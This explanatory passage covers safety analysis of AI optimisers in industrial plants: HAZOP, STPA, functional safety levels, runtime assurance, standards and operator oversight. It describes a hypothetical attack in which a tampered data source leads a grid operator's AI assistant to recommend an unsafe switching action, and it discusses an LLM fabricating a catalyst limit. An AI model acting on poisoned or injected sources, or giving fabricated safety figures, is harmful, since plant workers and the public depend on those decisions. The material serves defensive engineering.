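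The main danger is thermal runaway, which HSE says begins when a reaction produces heat faster than the vessel loses it. Suppose the reaction produces 600 kW at 80 °C, and that this doubles with every further 10 °C. With the water valve fully open, the jacket removes 15 kW for each degree of difference between the reactor and the water, which is at 20 °C. At a reactor temperature of T:

heat produced = 600 × 2^((T − 80) ÷ 10)

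maximum heat removed = 15 × (T − 20)

At 80 °C the jacket can remove 900 kW, which is more than the reaction produces. At 90 °C the reaction produces 1,200 kW and the jacket can remove only 1,050 kW. Heat production and removal are equal at about 87.5 °C. Above that, the reactor keeps getting hotter even with the valve fully open, and the rising pressure can burst the vessel. Because a hotter reactor makes more product, an optimiser trained only to increase output will tend to move towards this limit.

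### HAZOP

The chemical company ICI developed HAZOP in the 1960s, according to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, and it is now standard practice worldwide. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe the procedure, which comes down to five steps:

1. The team picks one part of the plant, usually a pipe, and the designer explains what it is for and how it should behave.
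2. The chair takes a guide word such as "more", "less" or "no" and applies it to a quantity. "More flow", for example, is a deviation from the design.
3. The team works out what could cause the deviation and what would follow from it.
4. The team checks whether existing safeguards are enough. If they aren't, it records a problem and names someone to solve it.
5. The team repeats this for the other guide words, then for the other pipes, and finally reviews the whole section of plant.

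A typical team has five to eight people, including engineers, managers and operating staff. The chair should be experienced in the method and independent of the operator. The team uses the meeting to find problems and leaves difficult solutions until later so that it can cover the whole plant.

The department says engineers can also apply HAZOP, in modified form, to electronic control systems. For the optimiser, the "pipe" is the signal that carries the set point to the PLC. The team should add someone who helped train the model, because few process engineers will know what was in the training data. Its record might look like this:

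| Deviation in the set point | Cause | Consequence | Existing protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too high | Scale has built up in the cooling jacket since the model was trained | The reaction produces more heat than the jacket can remove, and runs away | A separate trip stops the feed at 86 °C; a relief valve limits the pressure |
| Too low | A faulty analyser reports impurities, so the optimiser cools the reactor | Unreacted liquid builds up and reacts all at once when the temperature rises | An interlock stops the feed below 70 °C |
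| Late or absent | The link to the AI server slows down or fails | The PLC keeps an old set point after operators have increased the feed | A high-temperature alarm; nothing makes the PLC reject an old value |
| Wrong for the material | The plant switches to a catalyst that is missing from the training data | A second reaction starts and produces more heat | The 86 °C trip, but engineers chose that limit for the old catalyst |
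| Raised in three reactors at once | Three identical optimisers respond to the same conditions | The shared cooling water runs short | A low-flow alarm on each reactor; nothing limits their combined demand |

The last three rows are problems for the team to record, because the existing protection doesn't fully cover them. The team calculates separately how much protection each row needs.

A low temperature can be as dangerous as a high one because it can leave material unreacted. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, explains that if cooling fails while unreacted material is still in the vessel, the temperature rises in proportion to the amount of that material. The extra heat may then start a second reaction in which the contents decompose. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, warns that teams are more likely to miss runaway reactions if they apply the guide words only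 to specific quantities such as temperature and pressure. They should also apply them to the reaction itself, where "part of" would prompt them to consider an incomplete reaction that leaves liquid behind.

### What HAZOP misses when a component has learned from data

The team can't check a learned model term by term, as it could a formula that an engineer had written for the set point. Touzet and colleagues make this point about the most advanced AI, whose developers have no complete blueprint of its internal logic, and it holds to a lesser degree for a small neural network. The team can write "model error" in the cause column, but nobody can work out from that what to fix.

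Combinations of deviations are also hard to analyse. A HAZOP team usually considers one deviation at a time, but a model may give a bad answer when several inputs are each slightly unusual. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the number of combinations explodes when analysts consider too many deviations. If the optimiser has ten inputs and each can be low, normal or high, there are 59,049 combinations. At five minutes each, the team would need about 615 eight-hour days to review them.

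HAZOP also focuses on the design and operation of the plant, so the team may never discuss how the model was made. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) propose running the study at three levels: the whole system, the process of building the model, and the model's internal layers. They give some guide words new meanings, so that "less" can refer to too little training data as well as too little water. They call mistakes in building the model "latent hazards" because they cause harm only through the equipment the model later influences.

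For the reactor, this second study could matter more than the first. The historian may show that batches at 85 °C nearly always ended well. But if operators often kept those batches safe by starting a backup cooling pump, and the historian didn't record the pump, the model will learn that 85 °C is safe without it. An experienced operator could easily tell the team about the pump. Qi and colleagues tried their method on the vision system of one underwater robot. Their test shows how to use the method, but not how many more hazards it would find in a chemical plant.

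### STPA

Nancy Leveson developed STPA because accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to switch off the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, which engineers knew about but had not put in the software requirements. As a result, the software switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though no part was broken.

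STPA has four steps:

1. Analysts state the losses to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a reactor too hot for its cooling system.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back.
3. They examine each command for ways it could be unsafe.
4. They work out why an unsafe command might occur, or why the equipment might not carry out a safe one.

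A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller doesn't give it when it is needed, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* applies these categories to a reactor in which a computer opens and closes a catalyst valve and a cooling-water valve. Opening the catalyst valve is unsafe if the water valve is shut. Reversing that statement gives the safety rule that the computer must not open the catalyst valve unless the water valve is open.

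For the optimiser, the analysts might write down these unsafe commands:

- The optimiser does not lower the set point when operators increase the feed.
- It raises the set point while the jacket has lost cooling capacity.
- It raises the set point before operators have finished switching cooling pumps.
- It keeps a high set point for too long after the catalyst changes.

Analysts include a command on this list even if a trip should prevent the accident, because the trip might fail too. They then look for what could cause each command. With the fouled jacket, no sensor measures the scale, so the optimiser lacks information it needs. The owner could calculate the jacket's performance from its water flow and temperatures, and block any increase when performance is poor. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) recommends repeating the analysis after adding a control like this,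 because it changes the control structure.

STPA can also reveal a conflict that the HAZOP table would probably miss. A worried operator lowers the set point from 84 to 80 °C, and five minutes later the optimiser raises it again. Both values are normal and nothing has broken. The hazard is that two controllers can change the same set point and nobody has decided which has priority.

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes found by older methods, including HAZOP, and many more, at much lower cost. They are promoting their own method, so independent evidence would be worth more. The most persuasive of the eight comparisons in Thomas's tutorial is a blind study by the Electric Power Research Institute, in which only STPA found the scenario behind a real accident. But all eight compare STPA with fault trees or other established analyses, not with HAZOP. An owner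 with an existing HAZOP should keep it and use STPA for the connections between the AI, the operators and the other controls.

A learned component makes the fourth step of STPA harder. Analysts can still say which set points would be dangerous, since this depends on the reactor, but they can't read the model to find out when it would choose one. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) replace some of this reasoning with experiments. They trained a simulated delivery drone by trial and error, divided its mission into phases, and tested each phase under conditions such as wind. In still air, the drone got past a tree in all 20 flights. Its success rate fell to 95% in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18, because its training had included too little wind.

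The experiment also shows that a success rate can hide a hazard, because even in the 20 successful flights the drone came closer to the tree than its safety rule allowed. Twenty flights are also too few to establish safety. A drone that crashed in 14% of flights would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing all 20. Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, where 5% of flights failed. A reactor owner would need a far stricter standard. Senczyszyn and colleagues do say that their method can't guarantee finding every hazard and that a simulation may leave out some real ones.

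STPA analysts, like HAZOP teams, can overlook how the model is built. According to the survey in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), most studies examined only how the system operates after deployment.

### Why the set point goes wrong

CISA and its partners point out that good sensor data is hard to collect in a plant with many kinds of equipment. Bad data can cause harm both in training and in service. During training, it teaches the model something false. If a technician takes a sample at ten o'clock and enters the result at noon, the model may link the product's purity to the wrong temperature. In service, bad data leads even a good model to give wrong answers. An analyser with a blocked sample line may go on reporting its last value for hours, and a simple check for impossible readings won't catch this because the value is plausible.

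Model drift occurs when the plant changes and the model stays the same. If scale reduces the jacket's cooling by a fifth, the jacket removes at most 12 kW per degree instead of 15. Heat production then equals maximum cooling at about 83.5 °C instead of 87.5 °C. A set point of 84 °C left 168 kW of spare cooling when the model was trained, but now leaves a shortfall of 24 kW. The trip at 86 °C also no longer provides a margin, because engineers chose it for a clean jacket. Output stays high until the reactor runs away, so an owner who tracks only production would not notice the drift.

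Drift has other causes. Cooling water warms up in summer, suppliers change their raw materials, and engineers alter the production process. The optimiser can also contribute to its own drift. If it keeps the reactor at 84 °C for a year, the new data will contain very little about 80 °C, the temperature operators would return to if something went wrong. A model retrained only on that data would make less reliable predictions at 80 °C.

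Conditions can also change suddenly to ones missing from the model's training data, as when the plant switches catalyst. The model will still produce a set point, which looks no different from one based on thousands of similar batches. Checking each input against its past range catches some of these cases but misses new combinations of familiar values. Suppose the plant has run at full feed only in winter, when its cooling water is cold. If a large order required full feed during a heatwave, the feed rate and water temperature would each be within their past ranges, but the model would have no data on the two together.

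Language models can cause harm in a different way, by fabricating a plausible answer. An operator might ask an assistant for the new catalyst's maximum temperature and get 95 °C, when the supplier's data sheet lists 82 °C. If the operator enters 95 °C as the optimiser's upper limit, the optimiser could run the reactor too hot for the catalyst, even though the language model has no connection to the reactor. CISA and its partners say LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

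Late output can be dangerous even when the calculation is correct. A set point that suited the reactor at 14:00 may be too high at 14:10 if operators have increased the feed since then. Regular delays can also make a control loop unstable. If the optimiser acts on old temperature readings, it may keep raising the set point because the readings don't yet show the effect of its last increase, then lower the set point too far once they do.

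The agencies also warn that AI can couple a plant's actions more tightly, so that one failure leads to others. Three copies of one optimiser running three reactors might all make the same change in the same minute, which three human operators would seldom do. Each change would depend on cooling water that the other reactors were also using, and a team that studied each reactor separately would miss the problem. The copies would also share any training error, so a second copy is a poor backup for the first.

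### When safety, security and reliability conflict

A remedy for one hazard, such as an emergency shutdown, can create another. For the reactor, stopping the feed and opening the cooling valve is usually safe, but also stopping the stirrer or the cooling pump could start a runaway reaction. On a power grid, disconnecting a generator protects that generator but leaves the others to carry its load. If they can't, more of them disconnect, and hospitals may lose power. CISA and its partners note that each infrastructure sector has its own safe states, so a supplier should not copy "if in doubt, shut down" from a chemical plant to a grid. Turning off the AI also doesn't require shutting down the process, since the reactor could go back to a fixed 80 °C and continue production.

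Logins create a conflict between security and safety, as with the control-room screen that locks after three wrong passwords. One solution is to let operators stop the feed with a physical button in the control room, without logging in, but require a login to change the optimiser's limits. This works for the reactor because an intruder who pressed the button would ruin a batch but probably not injure anyone. On a grid, the same button could let an intruder cause a blackout, so the owner might need to guard the room more closely or require two people to act. The right balance between access and protection therefore depends on the system's safe state.

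Retraining makes a model more accurate but weakens the evidence that it is safe, because the new version may behave differently in situations where the old one passed its tests. CISA and its partners tell owners to keep refining models with new plant data and to validate them continuously, but doing both is hard. If the owner retrains the optimiser every month and needs three weeks to test each version, every model is three weeks out of date when it enters service and is replaced a month later. Retraining only when the plant has changed enough to matter would make testing easier, but the owner would have to accept a somewhat less accurate model in the meantime. Security patches raise a similar problem because they can also change a system that has already passed its tests.

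### The CSIRO review

HAZOP and STPA usually cover one plant or system. *SoK*, a review published in August 2026 by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has a wider scope. It covers 226 sources on the security of large general-purpose AI systems, such as language models and agents, in critical infrastructure. It groups the risks into five "risk dynamics", the ways risk arises, spreads and escapes control.

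In one scenario, a company that runs a power grid uses a vendor's AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and support decisions. The assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and advisories from suppliers. An attacker tampers with one of these sources. When the grid is under stress, the assistant recommends a switching action that looks like normal procedure but is unsafe. An operator who is short of time and overwhelmed by alerts accepts it. The action puts more stress on neighbouring systems, and other software reuses the same false information, which delays the recovery.

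| Risk dynamic | What it covers | Its part in the grid scenario | Sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability emergence | New abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders | AI helps the attacker produce a convincing deception | 157 |
| Infiltration pathways | Entry through data, models, suppliers or unapproved AI use | The false information enters through a source the assistant relies on | 65 |
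| Cross-system propagation | Spread through shared models, data and automated decisions | Other tools reuse the information, and stress spreads across the grid | 23 |
| Control authority | Loss of people's practical ability to intervene | The operator has too little time to question the advice | 40 |
| Response capacity | The organisation's ability to detect, contain and recover | Staff and vendor are unsure who must do what | 35 |

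In a list of threats, this attack would appear as data poisoning, prompt injection or a supplier compromise. Each label suggests a useful defence, but an owner couldn't tell from any of them how one altered document could disturb a grid. The five dynamics lead the owner to ask what else uses the assistant's output, whether the operator has time to check it, and who can disconnect it at night. These questions would still matter if the false information came from an honest mistake. STPA analysts would also ask some of them when drawing the control structure. The review adds more on attackers, suppliers and the organisation's ability to recover.

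The review doesn't show how likely these risks are. The grid scenario is hypothetical, and Thapa and colleagues describe their work as a qualitative synthesis rather than a statistical analysis. They chose the five dynamics before sorting the evidence, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured risks that fit the framework. The source counts overlap, and they measure how much researchers have published rather than how often failures happen. Evidence is thinnest for failures that spread between systems, with 23 sources, although these could affect the most people. One mechanism in this group still deserves an owner's attention. AI systems meant to protect equipment could amplify a disturbance by reacting to one another. An owner with several such systems can test for this in a simulation of the plant without waiting for better statistics.

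## Limiting what the AI may do and protecting the plant independently

Some of the problems on the reactor team's list can't be fixed inside the model, such as the optimiser's errors about a catalyst that was missing from its training data. But the owner can restrict what the optimiser may do and keep protection that works even when the optimiser is wrong. The plant depends more on that protection as the optimiser gets more authority.

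### A ladder of authority

An owner can set the AI's permissions on a scale of five steps, where each step adds requirements to those of the earlier steps. The division into advisory and active AI is too coarse for this purpose.

| Step | What the AI may do at the reactor | What the owner needs first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Read only | Analyse copies of plant data for engineers to study | A data path that carries nothing back to the plant |
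| 2. Advise | Recommend a set point that an operator may enter | A measurement the operator can check without the AI, and time to check it |
| 3. Change settings within operating limits | Move the set point between 76 and 82 °C | Limits enforced outside the AI, a tested fallback and a new risk calculation |
| 4. Change control logic | Rewrite the PLC program that works the valve | Offline tests, an engineer's approval of each version and a way to restore the old one |
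| 5. Act in a safety function | Decide when to stop the feed | Compliance with functional safety standards, and evidence that the model fails rarely enough |

For step 1, CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out, so the AI has no standing connection into the plant network. Read-only access can become dangerous later. If an engineer connects the model's temperature estimate to an alarm, the estimate becomes part of the plant's protection, even though the model can't write to anything.

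For step 2, the agencies suggest passing recommendations through the plant's existing change management process. That works for a new maintenance date or a weekly production target, but it is too slow for a set point that changes every five minutes, so the operator has to judge each of those recommendations as it arrives.

At step 3, the limits belong in the PLC. If the optimiser enforces its own limits, the fault that corrupts its output may disable them as well. The PLC also needs more than a maximum and a minimum. It might reject any change larger than 0.5 °C, discard any set point more than ten minutes old, and ignore the optimiser for an hour after an operator changes the temperature, so that the optimiser doesn't undo the operator's correction.

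Step 4 adds more risk than it appears to, because a new control program can remove the limits that made step 3 acceptable. Where AI actively updates control logic, the agencies want safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger human involvement. A stricter and simpler rule is that the AI may draft a program but only an engineer may install it. Under either rule, the AI should have no means of writing to the SIS.

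Owners should grant these permissions one function at a time. The same product might advise on one reactor and adjust another.

### Functional safety and SILs

From step 3 upwards, the owner needs to know how much the independent protection can be trusted. Two international standards provide the method. Manufacturers use the general standard, IEC 61508, to develop safety equipment, and IEC 61511 applies it to safety instrumented systems in the process industry. Engineers use the hazard and risk analysis to assign a required safety integrity level (SIL) to each of the system's safety functions (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, *AI and Functional safety*, 2024).

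| SIL | Chance of failing when needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The table applies to functions that the plant needs no more than once a year. For functions it needs more often, IEC 61508 instead limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

A shut-off valve that sits idle for years can stick without anyone noticing. Suppose hidden failures occur at a rate of λ a year and the crew tests the valve every T years. On average a failure lasts half the test interval before the crew finds it, so the probability of failure on demand is roughly

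λ × T ÷ 2

If a valve has one hidden failure in 50 years (λ = 0.02 per year) and is tested every year (T = 1), the average chance that it is stuck is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, or 1 in 100. With a second valve in the same pipe that fails independently, the chance that both are stuck is about (λ × T)² ÷ 3, or 1 in 7,500. But if one failure in ten comes from a cause that blocks both valves, such as dirty liquid, the chance is about 1 in 900. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause, which is why safety engineers care so much about independence.

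A learned model doesn't wear out like hardware, so an annual test doesn't restore it, and an identical copy will give the same wrong answer to the same input. Engineers call this a systematic failure, which only a change to the design or the way of working can remove. A SIL therefore also requires disciplined specification, design and checking of software. Machine learning fits this requirement badly because data, rather than a written specification, determines much of a model's behaviour.

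Independence also limits how much risk reduction an owner may claim for ordinary control equipment. Under IEC 61511, a control system that doesn't meet the standard for safety systems can count for no more than a tenfold reduction in risk. The optimiser and the PLC limits around it fall into this category.

### A layer-of-protection calculation

Engineers use layer-of-protection analysis to check whether a plant has enough protection. They estimate how often a dangerous demand occurs, meaning an event that would cause an accident if nothing intervened, then multiply by the chance that each independent layer fails:

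accidents a year = demands a year × chance that alarm and operator fail × chance that SIS fails

The figures in this example are invented. Before the optimiser is installed, the reactor has 0.1 dangerous demands a year. A high-temperature alarm and the operator's response to it fail 1 time in 10, and the SIS fails 1 time in 1,000. The owner will tolerate 0.0001 runaways a year. The optimiser runs the reactor nearer its limit, which raises demands to 0.5 a year.

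| | Before the optimiser | Optimiser with separate alarm | Optimiser with alarm based on its estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous demands a year | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alarm and operator fail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| SIS fails | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Runaways a year | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |

With a separate alarm, the risk is five times higher than before but still half of what the owner tolerates. Under the British ALARP rule, the owner would have to consider reducing it further, and a slightly lower maximum set point might do so at very little cost.

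In the last column, the alarm sounds when the AI's own estimate of the reactor temperature exceeds the alarm limit. If that estimate is lower than the true temperature, the optimiser overheats the reactor and the alarm does not sound. The alarm therefore gets no credit for reducing risk, which leaves the risk at five times the tolerable level. The operator's screen may look the same, since the alarm still has the same name and colour.

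Even a partial loss of credit can matter. If x is the share of demands in which the AI's error also silences the alarm, the risk is 0.5 × (x + 0.1 × (1 − x)) × 0.001. This risk exceeds 0.0001 once x is greater than one in nine.

The cheapest remedy is a separate temperature sensor wired to an ordinary alarm. Without one, the owner would need either an SIS that failed on only 1 in 5,000 demands, which is well inside SIL 3, or operating limits that brought demands back down to 0.1 a year, which would only just meet the tolerance.

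The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. If demands occurred at 0.5 a year, the plant would have a 61% chance of getting through its first year without one, so one such year would reveal little about the true rate. The figure of 1 in 1,000 covers stuck valves and failed sensors, but not a trip limit set too high for a jacket fouled with scale, which would fail in the same way every time. The example gives no credit to the relief valve because engineers would first have to show that it could vent a runaway reaction.

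### Runtime assurance

Every demand adds to the calculated risk, so it is better to stop the optimiser's mistakes before they reach the alarm or the SIS. Engineers can do this with runtime assurance, in which simple, trusted software checks a complicated controller while it runs. The best-known form is the Simplex design. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) explains it with the example of the Boeing 777, which had an advanced flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

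At the reactor, the design has three parts:

- The optimiser proposes a set point.
- A checker, which engineers can test fully, accepts the proposal, cuts it back to a hard limit or rejects it.
- A simple controller, which holds the reactor at a fixed 80 °C, takes over if the checker rejects the proposal or loses contact with the optimiser.

The checker tests whether the simple controller could still keep the reactor safe after the optimiser's command, not whether the command is a good one. Engineers first work out the recoverable set R, which contains every state from which the simple controller can keep the plant safe. When the plant is in state x, the checker allows a command u only if every state that could follow lies in R, even under the worst disturbance the engineers have assumed.

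The checker must act early enough for the cooling to take effect. Suppose the reactor can heat up by 0.5 °C a minute and extra cooling water takes three minutes to have an effect. The temperature may then rise another 1.5 °C after the checker acts. To keep the reactor below the SIS trip at 86 °C, the simple controller must take over before it reaches 84.5 °C.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC cover such designs in technical report TR 5469, whose text is also an Indian standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report warns against setting hard limits too tightly, because an AI that constantly runs into them ends up copying the limiter and contributes nothing of its own.

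The reactor has this problem. With a clean jacket at 82 °C, the water can remove 930 kW, 35% more than the 689 kW the reaction produces. After scale has cut the jacket's cooling by a fifth, the water can remove only 744 kW, 8% more than the reaction produces. If the owner wants cooling capacity to exceed heat production by at least 20% at all times, a fixed temperature limit has to suit the dirty jacket, so it must be 80 °C, the temperature at which the reactor already ran without AI.

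A limit that follows the jacket's condition wastes less. Under the same 20% rule, it would allow just over 84 °C when the jacket is clean and 80 °C when scale has built up. But the checker must then calculate the jacket's performance from flow and temperature readings, so it becomes more complicated and can be wrong. Its sensors should be separate from the optimiser's. A set point of 84 °C would also be only half a degree below the switching point, so ordinary temperature swings would keep triggering the fallback. The owner would probably settle for 82 or 83 °C.

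Some suppliers may offer a second AI model as the checker. TR 5469 permits this, but the owner must justify how independent the two models are. Like the optimiser, a learned checker is weak on inputs unlike its training data. ISO and IEC suggest building redundant models with different teams, training data, sensors and hardware. That should reduce shared errors, although two teams that use data from the same historian will both miss a backup pump if the historian never recorded it.

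Myklebust and colleagues propose separating monitoring from supervision, so that a monitoring component looks for drift and poor performance and a human supervisor decides how to respond, including whether to retrain the model. That seems right for decisions that can wait until morning, but when a reactor is minutes from its trip limit, the switch away from the AI has to be automatic.

CISA and its partners want AI-enabled processes to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. They also want owners to add the new failure states, including how to bypass the AI, to their safety and incident procedures. The simple fallback controller should track the current valve position while on standby so that it doesn't jerk the valve when it takes over. It must also run without the AI's server, network or estimates. It can't replace the SIS, because it shares a PLC with the rest of the ordinary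 control system.

### Two deployments of active AI

Two of the best-known cases of AI in direct control are at Google's data centres and a Japanese chemical plant. Both are on step 3 of the ladder and are now several years old.

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind reported that a learned model had cut the energy used for cooling data centres by up to 40%. At that stage, the system only recommended settings. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes how, by August 2018, it was controlling the cooling. Every five minutes, the AI took a snapshot from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and sent the settings it chose to the data centre.

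The safeguards resembled a Simplex design. The AI discarded actions in which it had low confidence. Software in the cloud checked the remaining actions against limits set by the operators, and the local control system checked them again against its own. If the AI failed or an operator switched it off, conventional rules took over. Google also kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some of the savings.

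The companies reported that savings grew from 12% to about 30% over roughly nine months. Their 2018 announcement did not include counts of rejected commands or fallbacks, which other plant owners would find more useful than the energy savings. In 2022, DeepMind researchers reported savings of about 9% and 13% from tests of a similar approach in two commercial buildings, carried out with the equipment maker Trane. Google has published much less about the system's performance in its own data centres since 2018.

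In January and February 2022, the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let an AI operate valves on a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant for 35 days in a row. Operators had previously worked these valves by hand because conventional automatic control couldn't cope. The AI had to keep the liquid at a suitable level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. It had learned by trial and error on a simulator, and the companies checked its behaviour before it took control through the plant's existing control system.

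The product met its specification throughout the trial. ENEOS Materials, which had since taken over the plant, formally adopted the AI in March 2023 after about a year of use. The two companies reported that it cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. The same model kept working after a maintenance shutdown, which is encouraging evidence about model drift.

Neither case provides much evidence about rare accidents. If the column had 0.5 dangerous demands a year, like the invented reactor, the 35-day trial would have had about a 5% chance of including even one. The comparison with manual control also doesn't show how much a well-designed conventional controller might have saved. Still, both owners gave the AI control in stages and kept conventional control underneath it, and those are the practices other plants can copy most safely.

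### Where an AI stands in relation to a safety function

Neither of those systems was meant to replace the plant's safety functions, but an AI can affect a safety function without being part of it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 provides a scheme for this, based on how a plant uses AI and how well engineers can assure it. The usage levels are as follows, with examples for the reactor.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
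| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automatic decisions possible | A model stops the feed |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model diagnoses a failing SIS sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool generates the trip logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | An AI tool suggests tests for the trip logic |
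| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The optimiser |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A maintenance model that works on exported data |

The optimiser belongs at level C because it changes how often the SIS has to act. ISO and IEC use almost exactly this case as their example. Under this scheme, a vendor is wrong to call an optimiser "not safety-related" just because it never acts on the SIS directly.

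The other half of the scheme sorts technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. One product can span several classes. For example, the program libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

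Class III technology has no accepted route to approval at levels A1 to C, and only level D allows a model to keep learning in service. An owner who lets the optimiser retrain itself overnight is therefore outside the scheme, even though the optimiser has no safety function.

Deciding between Class II and Class III is difficult because it depends on whether the extra methods are good enough for the job, and two competent assessors could disagree about the same network. TR 5469 also provides information rather than requirements, so suppliers can't comply with it as they can with IEC 61508.

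### Should a learned model ever make a safety decision?

CISA and its partners say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. The agencies are concerned that these models can fabricate answers, and that AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently.

It is unclear whether the agencies' phrase "AI such as LLMs" covers other learned models. Their table of uses includes small predictive models in controllers that help with "maintaining a known safe state", so they do not seem to rule out every learned component close to a safety task.

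The case for such a component is strongest when conventional equipment can't detect the danger. A fixed temperature limit doesn't respond to a person stepping towards a machine or to a slight change in vibration before a seal bursts. If the only alternative is no protection, a detector that misses one event in ten still prevents the other nine. Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at Pepperl+Fuchs, a German maker of industrial sensors, writes in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that anyone who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain after an accident why they took that risk. Kindermann can imagine that people will one day have to explain why they didn't use AI that would have prevented the accident. Some people think that day will never come, Kindermann adds, while others think it has already passed for simpler applications.

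Suppose a learned model detected the loss of cooling early and stopped the feed in four out of five cases before the ordinary alarm was needed. In the hypothetical calculation, demands would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 a year, and the risk would return to 0.00001.

The obstacle is gathering enough evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 1 time in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 realistic demands without a failure. At one demand every two years, the reactor would take 6,000 years to supply them. Nearly all the evidence would have to come from simulation, which is most likely to be wrong about the rare conditions in which the model might fail. The old trip at 86 °C is crude, but an engineer can test it completely in an afternoon.

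An owner can get much of the benefit without settling this argument by letting the learned model stop the feed early but not delay or block the conventional trip, and by giving the model no credit in the risk calculation. If the model fails silently, the plant is back at 0.00005 runaways a year, which is within the tolerance. TR 5469 assigns level C, rather than level A, to AI that clearly adds risk reduction and whose failure isn't critical to keeping risk at an acceptable level. The owner still has to check that an unnecessary stop is harmless, which it may not be on a power grid, and that operators don't start neglecting the ordinary alarm because the model usually acts first.

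Replacing the trip with the model would put AI inside a safety function, which Myklebust and colleagues foresee only "in rare cases". They list additional work for those cases, including analyzing the hazards the AI introduces, preparing the training data, testing the trained model, and monitoring its inputs and outputs in service. When they wrote in 2024, functional safety standards did not cover these phases. They see more immediate uses in the engineering around the SIS, such as checking a new hazard analysis against earlier ones or sorting failure reports, where an engineer can review the output.

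### The standards in 2026

ISO and IEC are developing TS 22440, a technical specification that will succeed TR 5469 and contain requirements. According to the project entry from the German standards body DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI tools for designing and verifying safety functions. Part 3 will give examples. The comment period on its committee draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026.

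TS 22440 was still a draft that summer, so a supplier who advertised compliance at that point could only have meant compliance with the draft. Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440 inside the standard* (2026), which announced a 30 June webinar by a committee member, warned that the content might change.

IEC 61508 is also being revised. According to an extract from BSI, the British standards body, the draft third edition applies to Class I technology, and to Class II with the extra requirements of TS 22440, but makes no such provision for Class III. Part 2 of the new edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, reached the formal approval stage on 29 May 2026. In Part 1, IEC clarifies how AI falls within the scope but mostly refers readers to guidance elsewhere.

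The process industry's own standard, IEC 61511, is further behind. The set of documents that IEC (2026) put on sale in February still contains the 2016 edition of the requirements, with a 2017 amendment. A refinery or chemical plant that wants a learned model inside its SIS therefore has to build much of the safety argument itself and persuade an independent assessor to accept it. An owner whose supplier offers a certificate for such a model should ask which standard and edition the assessor used, which usage level and technology class they assigned, and whether the certificate covers the trained model or only the computer it runs on.

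## Keeping operators able to judge, override and replace the AI

Owners often justify giving AI more authority by saying that a person stays in the loop and can step in. CISA and its partners expect several benefits from this: operators supply context, catch the AI's errors, learn to trust the system and stay in practice for emergencies. These benefits depend on five assumptions about whoever is on shift:

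- The operator notices a problem while there is still time to act.
- The operator has information that doesn't come from the AI.
- The operator understands the AI's output well enough to judge it.
- The operator may reject the output without risking a reprimand.
- The operator can still run the plant without the AI.

At the hypothetical reactor, the short time available is enough to make it hard for an operator to intervene. The operator, like the simple fallback controller, must step in before the temperature reaches 84.5 °C. If the temperature starts to climb from 82 °C by 0.5 °C a minute, the operator has five minutes to notice the rise, find the cause and respond.

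### Bainbridge's ironies

The case against relying on the operator predates machine learning in plants. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Those remaining tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and both get harder as the automation improves. Bainbridge wrote that the more advanced the control system is, "the more crucial may be the contribution of the human operator."

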